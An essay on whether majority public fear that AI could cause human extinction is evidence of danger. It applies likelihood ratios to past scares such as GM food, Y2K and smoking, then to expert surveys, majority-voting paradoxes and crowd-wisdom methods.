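Majorities in this record feared 70% of the real dangers and 50% of the false alarms, so the likelihood ratio for majority fear is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. A reader who gave AI a 0.2 probability of being a real danger would raise it to about 0.26 on learning that most people fear AI. If most people did not fear AI, the ratio would be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and she would lower her probability to about 0.13.

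The share of feared technologies that proved dangerous, 7 of 12 or 58%, depends on how many false alarms the record happens to contain, so it can't be used as the probability that AI is dangerous. If there were 100 false alarms and majorities had feared half of them, the share would be 7 of 57, or 12%, but the likelihood ratio would still be 1.4.

The method avoids the independence problem because the record already includes the effect of any common causes that swayed past majorities. But it assumes that AI is similar enough to the past cases for their record to apply, and it needs many cases. With only ten of each kind, a standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 2.9, so even this invented record couldn't show whether a majority's fear is evidence for or against a danger.

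### Apparent false alarms

Genetically modified (GM) food is the clearest case of a majority fearing something that scientists consider safe. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 57% of American adults thought GM foods generally unsafe to eat. *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (Pew Research Center, 2015) reports that 37% of the public thought them safe, compared with 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In 2016 the US National Academies found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had caused health or environmental problems.

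The 57% majority was less solid than it looks. In the 2016 survey behind Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*, which let people say they were unsure or choose a neutral answer, only 39% called GM foods worse for health than other foods, and 35% of all adults thought the risk was medium or high. By October 2019 the share calling GM foods worse for health had risen to 51%, according to Pew data reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). People in other countries were warier still. In an international Pew survey described in Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds* (2020), the median share who considered GM foods safe was 13%, and in eight countries more than half the public called them unsafe.

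Americans who feared GM food mostly didn't know that they were disagreeing with scientists. In the 2016 survey, 53% of adults believed that half or fewer of scientists thought GM foods safe. People who had heard a lot about the subject were also more likely to call GM foods worse for health (50%) than people who had heard nothing (20%). Following a debate can make people more afraid of something harmless. This is a reason to be cautious about the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which people who scored higher on a quiz about AI were more concerned about extinction.

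Whether the majority was right about mobile phones depends heavily on what danger people had in mind. In Eurobarometer's *Electromagnetic Fields* (2010), a survey of 26,602 people across the European Union, 67% said that mobile handsets affected their health at least to some extent, and 26% said to a large extent. The question didn't mention cancer, so someone whose phone kept waking them up could truthfully have said yes. High-voltage power lines worried slightly more people (70%). Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, notes that research does not support claims that such lines noticeably increase leukaemia.

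The Australian radiation safety agency ARPANSA (2024) reported that a review for the World Health Organization had found no association between mobile phone use and head cancers. ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence* (2025) reported the same for several other cancers. But American surveys did not find that a majority believed in the link. In a Harris Poll of 4,016 adults, reported in Healio's *Survey* (2017), 14% named mobile phones as a cancer risk. SurvivorNet gives 16% for another round of the same survey. The American Cancer Society found 30% when it asked people whether a statement about electronic devices was true or false.

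The Y2K bug was a fault in computers that stored only the last two digits of the year and so might take 2000 for 1900. According to Gallup's *American Concern About Y2K Continues to Drop* (1999), 34% of Americans in December 1998 expected it to cause major problems and 51% minor ones, but 63% thought banking or accounting systems were likely to fail. A year later, only 7% expected major problems and 70% expected minor ones. The 70% turned out to be right. On the first day of 2000, UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported a handful of glitches that engineers had quickly repaired.

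Americans' predictions about Y2K were less accurate for other countries than for their own. On December 28, 1999, 70% thought major problems were likely in other countries, but Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reported soon afterwards that none had come to light. In the same poll, 37% called major problems in the United States likely, although less than two weeks earlier only 7% had said the bug would cause them. The wording probably explains most of the difference, because 30 of the 37 points came from people who chose "somewhat likely". This supports the suspicion, raised by Yahoo's poll on AI, that many people call something "somewhat likely" without expecting it to happen.

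### Real dangers that majorities saw or missed

Smoking shows that a majority can recognise a danger and still underestimate it. In 1949, Gallup found that 60% of Americans thought cigarette smoking was harmful, though its follow-up questions suggest they had milder harms in mind than people do today. In 1954, when most Americans had heard reports linking cigarettes to lung cancer, only 41% told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of the disease, while 31% said it was not and 26% didn't know. Half a century after the first survey, nine in ten accepted the link.

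The public of the early 1950s feared that smoking harmed health in general, but not that it caused lung cancer, so whether to score it as having feared smoking depends on which danger is meant. The word "moderate" makes the Politico poll hard to score for the same reason.

The public was slow to accept that human activity was causing climate change. In Pew's 2014 survey, 50% of American adults said climate change was mostly due to human activity, compared with 87% of AAAS scientists. By then, governments had been receiving reports from an international scientific panel for more than two decades. In the same survey, 57% of adults said scientists generally agreed that human activity was warming the earth, so at least 7% must have believed that scientists agreed without accepting the claim themselves. The question was about the cause of climate change, so the answers don't show how many people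 thought climate change was dangerous.

The Harris Poll on cancer covered both real and supposed dangers. Majorities named tobacco (78%) and sun exposure (66%) as risk factors, but only 31% named obesity and 30% named alcohol. Few people named the two supposed dangers, mobile phones (14%) and caffeine (8%). Majorities therefore feared two of the four real dangers and neither of the supposed ones. On that record, a majority's fear would be strong evidence of danger, but its absence would be only weak evidence of safety. However, doctors had spent decades telling people about tobacco and the sun, based on millions of cancer cases, and the public has had no comparable instruction about AI.

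### Nuclear power and nuclear war

Whether people were right to fear nuclear power depends on what they thought would happen. Slovic's lay groups ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but the ranking doesn't show what harm they expected. People who believed that a reactor could have a major accident were right, as Chernobyl and Fukushima showed, but those who believed that nuclear plants would do more harm than the coal plants built in their place were probably wrong. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, blames fear of radiation for a reliance on coal that has killed hundreds of thousands of people through air pollution.

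Hansen and Tickner dispute both parts of that criticism in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter from the European Environment Agency. They cite a 1975 report that put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. At those rates, a country with 100 reactors would average one such accident every 2.5 to 250 years. They also argue that public fear was not the main reason American utilities stopped building reactors. By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, largely for financial reasons.

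Majority concern about nuclear war is even harder to score. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. No nuclear war has happened since, but, as with the danger hypothesis, survival doesn't show that the risk was small, so the case belongs in neither row of the table.

### Scoring the record

The next table lists the cases with both a poll and a reasonably settled verdict. For three of the dangers it shows two wordings that drew very different levels of alarm, and for smoking, two claims of different severity.

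| What respondents affirmed | Where and when | Share | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally unsafe to eat | US, 2014 | 57% | False alarm |
| GM foods pose a medium or high risk to health | US, 2016 | 35% | False alarm |
| Mobile handsets affect my health at least to some extent | EU, 2010 | 67% | Probably a false alarm |
| Mobile phones are a risk factor for cancer | US, 2017 | 14% | Probably a false alarm |
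| Y2K is likely to make banking or accounting systems fail | US, December 1998 | 63% | Did not happen |
| Y2K will cause major problems | US, December 1998 | 34% | Did not happen |
| Smoking is harmful | US, 1949 | 60% | Real danger |
| Smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer | US, 1954 | 41% | Real danger |
| Human activity is the main cause of climate change | US, 2014 | 50% | Real danger |

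If we use the survey wording that drew the most alarm, majorities feared all three false alarms but only one of the two real dangers, since the other reached only 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, which makes a majority's fear evidence that a technology is safe. If we use the wording that drew the least alarm, majorities feared none of the five, and the ratio is undefined. Five cases are too few to support a firm figure, and because the result depends so much on wording, a reliable estimate would need similarly worded questions as well as more cases.

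Researchers have compiled longer lists, but they counted warnings or regulations instead of majorities. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, describes how he re-examined 31 technological health warnings that had caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 (58%) true and 13 false. Those warnings mostly concerned illness or pollution, so this rate would be a poor prior for a warning of extinction.

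Mazur also found that true and false warnings differed from the start. A warning was more likely to be true if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from a government agent or a citizens' group. It was also more likely to be true if it appeared when other health scares were not already in the news. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage.

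If public alarm simply follows publicity, this last finding suggests that a majority's fear has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But all 31 warnings had already become controversies, so Mazur's comparison leaves out warnings that the press ignored, which may have been false more often. Public alarm also doesn't always follow publicity. Between December 1998 and December 1999, the share of Americans who had heard a great deal about Y2K rose from 39% to 67%, while the share who expected major problems fell from 34% to 7%. People seem to have taken in the news that engineers were fixing the computers, as they should if their opinion is to count as evidence.

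### What distorts the record

A false scare that gripped a whole country is more likely to be remembered than a harmless technology that a few people suspected and most ignored, because it makes a better story. In the illustrative table, suppose that historians forget four of the five false alarms that the majority did not fear. In the surviving record, majorities feared five of the six false alarms, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.4 to 0.84. Because the ratio is now below 1, the public's fear looks like evidence of safety, even though the public is no worse at judging danger.

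*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a CSIS essay, places fear of extinction in a long run of mistaken panics. Even a long list of such panics can't show how often the public was right to be afraid, because it leaves out the fears that were justified.

Lists of false alarms may also contain real dangers. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a risk that didn't exist. They found that about a third of the risks were real and that the science on another third was still unsettled. One of the real risks was acid rain, which critics had said posed little or no threat to American forests. A US government programme found in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some of the mistaken accusations came from industries that recruited scientists and politicians to cast doubt on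 the risks of their products.

They accepted only four of the 88 as genuine false alarms: a feared swine flu epidemic, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease. But they counted only cases in which a government had acted, so four is too low a count of the public's false alarms. They left out the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which began with a study of 12 children. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed there was one.

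When people avert a danger, it can look as if it never existed. The day after the Y2K deadline, government officials were already facing questions about whether the predictions of disaster had been overblown. John Koskinen, who led the US president's council on the problem, said that if the telecommunications and financial industries had not made repairs, "their systems would simply have not functioned". He had an interest in saying so, but he was probably right about some systems. In a later YouGov poll, 52% of Americans aged 30 and over said Y2K had caused no disruption at all.

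If two of the five feared false alarms in the illustrative table were in fact real dangers that people averted, then majorities feared 9 of 12 real dangers and 3 of 8 false alarms, and the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2. But defenders of a failed warning can always claim that the warning worked, so the claim needs evidence. For Y2K the evidence is mixed. Americans expected trouble abroad because they thought other countries had prepared less well. If they were right about the preparations, the lack of trouble abroad suggests that the danger was smaller than they feared.

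Ozone depletion is a clearer example of a danger that action reduced. As Mazur notes, scientists now broadly agree that CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy stratospheric ozone. Scientists had measured the damage before governments agreed to phase out the gases, so nobody has to guess what would have happened without the phase-out.

Verdicts can change too. The World Health Organization's cancer agency once classed radio waves as a possible carcinogen, on evidence that the leader of later reviews called limited. Those reviews found no link, but US officials have since reopened the question. HealthDay's *HHS Announces New Study of Cellphone Radiation and Health* (2026) reported in January that the US health department (HHS) would study mobile phone radiation, and that the Food and Drug Administration had removed web pages with its old conclusions. In September,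 HHS (2026) asked the public and experts for evidence on electromagnetic fields.

The US National Cancer Institute still says that the evidence so far suggests mobile phones do not cause cancer, and an official's decision to reopen the question does not change that evidence. Pappas (2026), in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, reports that low-quality studies have plagued the field, so more research may not settle the question soon. The alarm about mobile phones was probably false, but a careful scorer would count it as, say, nine tenths of a false alarm to reflect the remaining doubt.

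Extinction biases the record of past fears in a way that research cannot correct. Suppose most people on each of 100 planets fear a new technology. On 50 planets it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and on the other 50 it is harmless. Everyone dies on about five planets. People on the other 95 can look back at a fear that did not come true and conclude that their ancestors were foolish, even though the fear was justified on about 45 of those planets.

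Survival is slight evidence that the danger was never there. Someone on a surviving planet who began with even odds that the danger was real should lower them to 45 to 50, or a probability of about 47%. That small change hardly justifies the common argument that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Only past fears of smaller harms can test the public's judgement, because people would have survived to record the result even if the fears had proved correct.

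### Which cases resemble AI

Most scientists thought GM food was safe, and the best reviews find no link between mobile phones and cancer. With AI, by contrast, many researchers and several heads of the leading companies say the technology could cause extinction. The false alarms over GM food and phones therefore show that a majority can hold a fear that most scientists reject, but not how often a majority is wrong when many specialists are worried as well.

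Smoking and climate change resemble AI more closely in that scientists gave the warning. But the public lagged behind the scientists and worried too little, so majority belief was a poor guide to the danger. Another difference is that tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, whereas some AI developers warn about their own product. AI is also not yet as familiar a part of daily life as cigarettes were in 1954, when more than four in ten Americans smoked and many of them had a reason not to believe the reports.

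Y2K is the closest match to AI in expert support. The people who ran the computers said the danger was real and the work was necessary, and 59% of Americans agreed that the warnings were a necessary precaution. The majority also judged the outcome in its own country well. But engineers knew exactly what the fault was, how to repair it and when it would occur, and they could report their progress month by month. Nobody has a comparable list of repairs for AI, so the public can't follow how the work is going.

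Specialists can also share a false alarm, as they did over swine flu in 1976. After 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one died, US health officials advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. They were worried because the strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, major epidemics seemed to come every 11 years, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. The epidemic never came, and vaccination can't explain why, since only about 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine.

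The officials had reasoned from a handful of precedents, while those who warn of extinction from AI have none. Still, the officials were not necessarily wrong. If the chance of a deadly epidemic in 1976 was one in ten, they were right about the danger, even though the most likely outcome was that no such epidemic would occur.

Too few cases remain to calculate a likelihood ratio once we set aside those that least resemble AI. The record doesn't justify a ratio as large as the jury theorem's, or one as low as 0.5, which depends mainly on GM food and mobile phones. A reader could reasonably choose any ratio from 1, which would leave a probability of 0.2 unchanged, to 2, which would raise it to 0.33.

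## Combining the majority with expert opinion and other evidence

The record of past scares is consistent with a likelihood ratio from 1 to 2, and in the example of a single news source the ratio was at most 1.5. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore reasonable for the Politico majority, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The table applies this ratio to three readers with different priors and shows how much their posterior probabilities would change if the ratio were 1 or 5.

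| Probability of the danger hypothesis before the poll | After, if the ratio is 1 | After, if the ratio is 1.5 | After, if the ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 83% |

At 1.5, the reader who began at 1% still thinks the danger hypothesis is almost certainly false. The poll also doesn't bring the three readers closer together, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. The most worried reader's odds are 99 times the least worried reader's both before and after the poll.

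A ratio of 5 is hard to defend. It would hold if the probability of a majority like this were 0.75 when the danger is real and 0.15 when it isn't. In that case, if some of the makers of a harmless technology called it deadly, most people would be alarmed less than one time in six. That rate seems too low, given that a quarter of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about extinction by alien invasion.

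A reader who can't decide between ratios of 1 and 5 should average the probabilities behind them rather than the ratios themselves, which would give 3. If she gives equal weight to a 0.75 and a 0.15 chance of such a majority without a danger, the average is 0.45, and the ratio is 0.75 / 0.45, or about 1.7. Even a moderate suspicion that the public would have been alarmed anyway removes most of the poll's value as evidence.

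### Counting the same warning twice

These figures apply to a reader with no other evidence about AI, but almost everyone who reads about such polls has some. Two days before Politico began polling, L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported an estimate of more than 10% from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, and noted that the week's argument had drawn the attention of many people outside the field. A respondent who read about Hubinger's estimate and then chose "significant" was largely repeating it. A reader who has already weighed Hubinger's warning would count it twice by also giving the poll its full ratio.

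The earlier example of insiders' warnings shows the size of the error. The warning had a ratio of 1.6, and the coverage that relayed it had a ratio of 1.3. Once a reader knows that the insiders gave a warning, alarming coverage is equally likely whether or not they were right, so the correct ratio for both together is still 1.6. If she starts with a probability of 0.2, she should end at 0.29. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.08 and a probability of 0.34.

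The order in which she learns things makes no difference. If she sees the coverage first and moves by 1.3, the warning itself should then move her only by 1.6 / 1.3, or about 1.23. In general, the ratio for a new piece of evidence has to take account of everything already counted:

likelihood ratio of the poll, given the warnings = probability of the poll if there is a danger and experts have warned of it / probability of the poll if there is no danger and experts have warned of one anyway

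If experts' warnings would alarm most of the public with probability 0.85 when the experts are right and 0.80 when they are wrong, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Learning that most of the public is alarmed would then raise a reader's probability that the experts are right from 20% to only 21%. Kelly treats widespread belief as one item in a person's total evidence, and the same caution applies there, because the total must not include any item twice.

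Experts can repeat each other too. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes several researchers who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic. Some of them had done safety work inside other AI companies and probably had their own reasons. But people in a small field read the same papers and talk to one another, so five endorsements in one week are weaker evidence than five independent warnings.

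### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Hubinger is more worried than most of his colleagues. The largest survey with a question about extinction, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Of these, 1,321 were asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

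In May and June 2026, a more recent panel, from the Forecasting Research Institute, estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
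| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |

The top three rows cover more than extinction. The researchers' question includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive. The median estimate for extinction alone should therefore be lower. The typical expert in these surveys seems to reject the danger hypothesis, at least for this century, while the Politico majority accepts it if "moderate" is read generously.

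Many researchers disagree with the median, however. Between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A vote among all respondents on something close to the danger hypothesis would have been near a tie.

The people who answered may also be unusual. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that 15% of those it contacted responded. It took steps to limit non-response bias and points out that a larger survey of researchers got only 4%. But a 15% response rate could still distort the results considerably. If 45% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply, they would make up only about 29% of everyone contacted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a related worry by discussing the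 survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no response rate for its panel.

Experts, like the public, sound more alarmed when asked to answer in words rather than numbers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews in early October. Asked whether an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% called this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible. The total of 63% is about the same as the Politico majority. The sample is small and "major risk" can mean many things, but the similarity suggests that some of the gap between the public's 63% and the experts' 5% comes from asking the public for words and the experts for numbers.

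Experts' estimates also depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of the same catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The estimate was 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute had earlier judged that its median expert was underestimating progress. If that is still true, their overall estimate of 5% probably gives too much weight to the slow scenario.

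Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, doubts that a single probability can express what experts know. In Lohn's example, someone has seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, she might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have one. Similarly, an expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% because a quarter of her evidence points to it, whether she has strong evidence or almost none. Lohn would ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and against it.

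The distinction helps explain how, in a study that Lohn cites, one group could put the risk at 25% and another at 0.1%. It also suggests that someone who answers "moderate risk" may mean that she can't rule extinction out. Her answer would then reflect the limits of her knowledge and be very weak evidence about AI.

Someone who knows these surveys doesn't need to infer expert opinion from a public poll. Suppose she starts at 20% and judges medians this low to be 0.6 times as probable if the danger hypothesis is true as if it is false. Her probability falls to 13%. The poll, with its reduced ratio of 1.06, then raises it by less than one percentage point. The 0.6 is invented, and a reader who thinks most researchers have never studied the question would choose a figure closer to 1.

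### When public opinion would add something

The public isn't only repeating the experts, because the two groups give different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The public's estimate was 35%, compared with a median of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public's estimate was lower even though most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

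This rules out simple copying, but disagreeing with experts is not enough to make an opinion informative. The public's answers would add information to the experts' answers only if the public's depended on something true about AI that the experts had missed or misjudged. Pollsters could look for signs of that in several ways.

Pollsters could separate respondents by what they had heard. About three in ten people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had not followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If that group were as alarmed as everyone else, the companies' warnings would explain less of the majority's alarm, though films and older news might explain the rest.

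Pollsters could also ask people what they have seen for themselves. A call-centre worker may know that her employer put an AI system in charge of refunds before anyone had tested it. Thousands of such reports would give many AI researchers evidence they can't otherwise get about how carefully companies use AI, though it would bear only indirectly on the risk of extinction.

Another possibility is to recruit people at random, let them question experts on both sides for several days, and then ask what they think. They would still have no evidence of their own, but they would be a check on the experts' reasoning. Random selection matters a great deal. When *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, the mean estimate was 50.5% before the event began. The question differed slightly from the one researchers answered in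 2023, and AI had advanced since then, but the paper also attributes the result partly to the audience having chosen to come.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

So far the majority has had to judge only one proposition, but a person who wants to learn from the public might adopt whatever most people believe about each step in the argument for danger. In *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2007) showed that this can lead to contradictions when some of those beliefs depend on others. He considers deferring sensible in simpler cases, such as when you think you saw a car go through a red light but most of the other bystanders, who had an equally good view, say otherwise.

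Suppose the public consists of three groups of equal size, and everyone accepts that we face extinction if and only if AI will surpass us and we could not control such AI.

| | AI will surpass us | Such AI could not be controlled | So we face extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's beliefs are consistent, but someone who follows the majority in each column will believe that AI will surpass us, that nobody could control it, and that we don't face extinction. Legal scholars found the same pattern in courts that must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. *Democracy and Argument* explains that a group can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly, and that the two procedures can give opposite results.

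Yahoo's survey shows a similar tension. Majorities thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and also likely that it will destroy humanity. Anyone who adopted both beliefs would have to give up the usual argument for the danger, which assumes that AI will surpass human intelligence.

Pettit suggested that requiring a larger majority would help. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, worked out how large it must be. In the example, the three beliefs that AI will surpass us, that nobody could control it, and that we do not face extinction contradict each other. If more than two thirds of people hold each belief, then fewer than one third reject each one. Even without overlap, those three groups can't include everyone, so at least one person must hold all three beliefs and be inconsistent. If every individual is consistent, three such majorities are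 therefore impossible.

To rule out a contradiction among k propositions, the majority for each must exceed (k − 1)/k. This threshold is two thirds for three propositions and three quarters for four, so Pettit's suggestion of 70% works for three but not for four. The Politico majority is 63% of all respondents, which is too small even for three propositions. Leaving out the unsure raises it to 74%, which is enough for three but just short of the threshold for four.

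An argument with ten linked steps needs a threshold of 90%, and majorities above that are rare on any disputed question. List accepts that full consistency may be out of reach and suggests settling for a threshold that prevents the most blatant contradictions, those among only a few propositions.

A supermajority can also support some claims without supporting what follows from them. If 80% of people believe that AI will surpass us and 80% believe that nobody could control it, perhaps only 60% believe both. Someone who defers to the public whenever at least 70% agree would then accept both premises but have no view on the conclusion that AI will cause extinction. List points out that consistent beliefs can still be false.

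He also shows that people who are good at judging simple claims may be worse at judging combinations of them. Someone with a 0.7 chance of recognising each of two true claims has only a 0.49 chance of recognising both, if the two judgements are independent. A majority of such people would probably miss a real danger that depended on both claims.

Their answers could still be very informative. If one premise were false, such a person would accept both with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and if both were false, with probability 0.09. So about 490 of 1,000 independent respondents would say yes if the danger were real, and at most about 210 if it were not. A poll in which 48% said yes would be excellent evidence of danger, even though the majority said no.

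Pettit's objection is to adopting the majority's beliefs outright. A reader who only adjusts her probabilities is less vulnerable to it, but she can make the same mistake if she adjusts them one at a time. Suppose she gives each premise a probability of 0.5, treats them as independent, and so gives extinction 0.25. The three groups' majorities then multiply her odds on each premise by 1.5 and divide her odds on extinction by 1.5. She ends up with 0.6 for each premise and 0.18 for extinction, which is inconsistent, because if two claims each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true is at least 0.2. She can avoid this by asking how probable the whole pattern of answers is in each possible situation and revising all her probabilities together.

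### Getting more from a crowd than its majority

A yes-or-no count discards most of what people could tell a pollster, so one improvement is to ask for probabilities and take the median. The median shows how the majority would vote at every threshold. If it is 5%, a majority would agree that the risk is at least 4% and deny that it is at least 10%. The median also limits the influence of a few extreme answers. In the 2023 survey of researchers, a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean to 16.2%, above the threshold of the danger hypothesis, while the median stayed below it.

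This method is harder to use with the public. When researchers connected with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked ordinary people for the chance of human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording of the question and one in 15 million with another, so few people can have had a definite number in mind. Even the higher figure is below one in ten. This is another reason to doubt that everyone who chose "moderate" in the Politico poll would accept the danger hypothesis, although alarm about AI has grown since then.

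Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a cleverer method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Philadelphia is large and famous, so most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 80% of people will say yes. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people don't know this, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 76.5%, higher than the actual 65%. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, and it is the correct answer.

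Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

The method could in principle solve a problem with the Politico poll. With a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.70, a poll is evidence of danger only if more than about 72.5% of respondents are alarmed, and no outsider knows that threshold. The respondents' average prediction could replace it. Suppose they know what share of the public would be alarmed if the danger were real and what share if it weren't, but not whether it is real. They will predict a share between 70% and 75%. The actual share will be 75%, above the average prediction, if the danger is real, and 70%, below it, if it isn't.

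To use this method on AI, a pollster would have to ask people what share of others accept the danger hypothesis. Politico's published figures cover only respondents' own views. If people who took a side had predicted on average that 65% would see a danger, the actual 74% would make "danger" the surprisingly popular answer, but if they had predicted 80%, the answer would be "no danger". Headlines about frightened majorities could easily raise these predictions and so change the method's result without any change in AI.

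The method also depends on a minority who know something and realise that others don't. In the Philadelphia question, those are the people who have learnt the capital. For AI, they might be engineers with inside knowledge. But a minority can be confident and know it is outnumbered, and still be wrong. If 4% of people thought the moon landings were fake and everyone predicted that only 2% did, the method would give "fake" as the right answer. If nobody has good evidence about extinction, no way of combining answers can produce it.

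### A majority's claim on policy

A ferry captain about to leave port ahead of a storm might put the chance of sinking at 3%, while 140 of his 200 passengers want to wait until morning. He learns almost nothing about the storm from their vote, but his knowledge of storms doesn't qualify him to decide that a 3% chance of drowning is acceptable to them.

A majority's claim to shape AI policy can rest on the fact that people will bear the consequences and that each has an equal right to a say, without assuming that they are good at estimating risks. Some defenders of democracy do rely on the public's judgement. Landemore argues in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* that majority rule is valuable partly because it tends to produce smart decisions in the normal circumstances of politics. Human extinction is well outside those circumstances, so that argument is weakest here, but the argument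 from an equal right to a say is unaffected.

Many of the disagreements in the polls are about values. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that a large share of people in several of the countries Politico surveyed would accept their own country falling behind if that made AI development safer and more responsible. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump's voters think the United States should stay ahead even if that means taking risks. Better forecasts might change some of these people's minds, but no forecast can show how much safety a country should give up for an advantage over its rivals.

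Support for a policy depends on how the question is worded, as belief in a danger does. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress found 68% of likely voters in favour of a bill to pause advanced AI development until there are rules and to ban superintelligent AI permanently, with 25% opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. But CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and Politico found that slightly less than half supported a pause. Legislators who want to follow the majority still have to work out which policy it supports, and a poll taken during a week of alarming news is a poor substitute for an election or a long public debate.

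The public's claim to a say over the risks it faces still holds when the evidence of danger is weak, but it doesn't add to that evidence. A senator who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% can vote for a pause because her constituents don't want to run even that risk. But she would be wrong to tell them that their poll answers had shown the risk to be higher.
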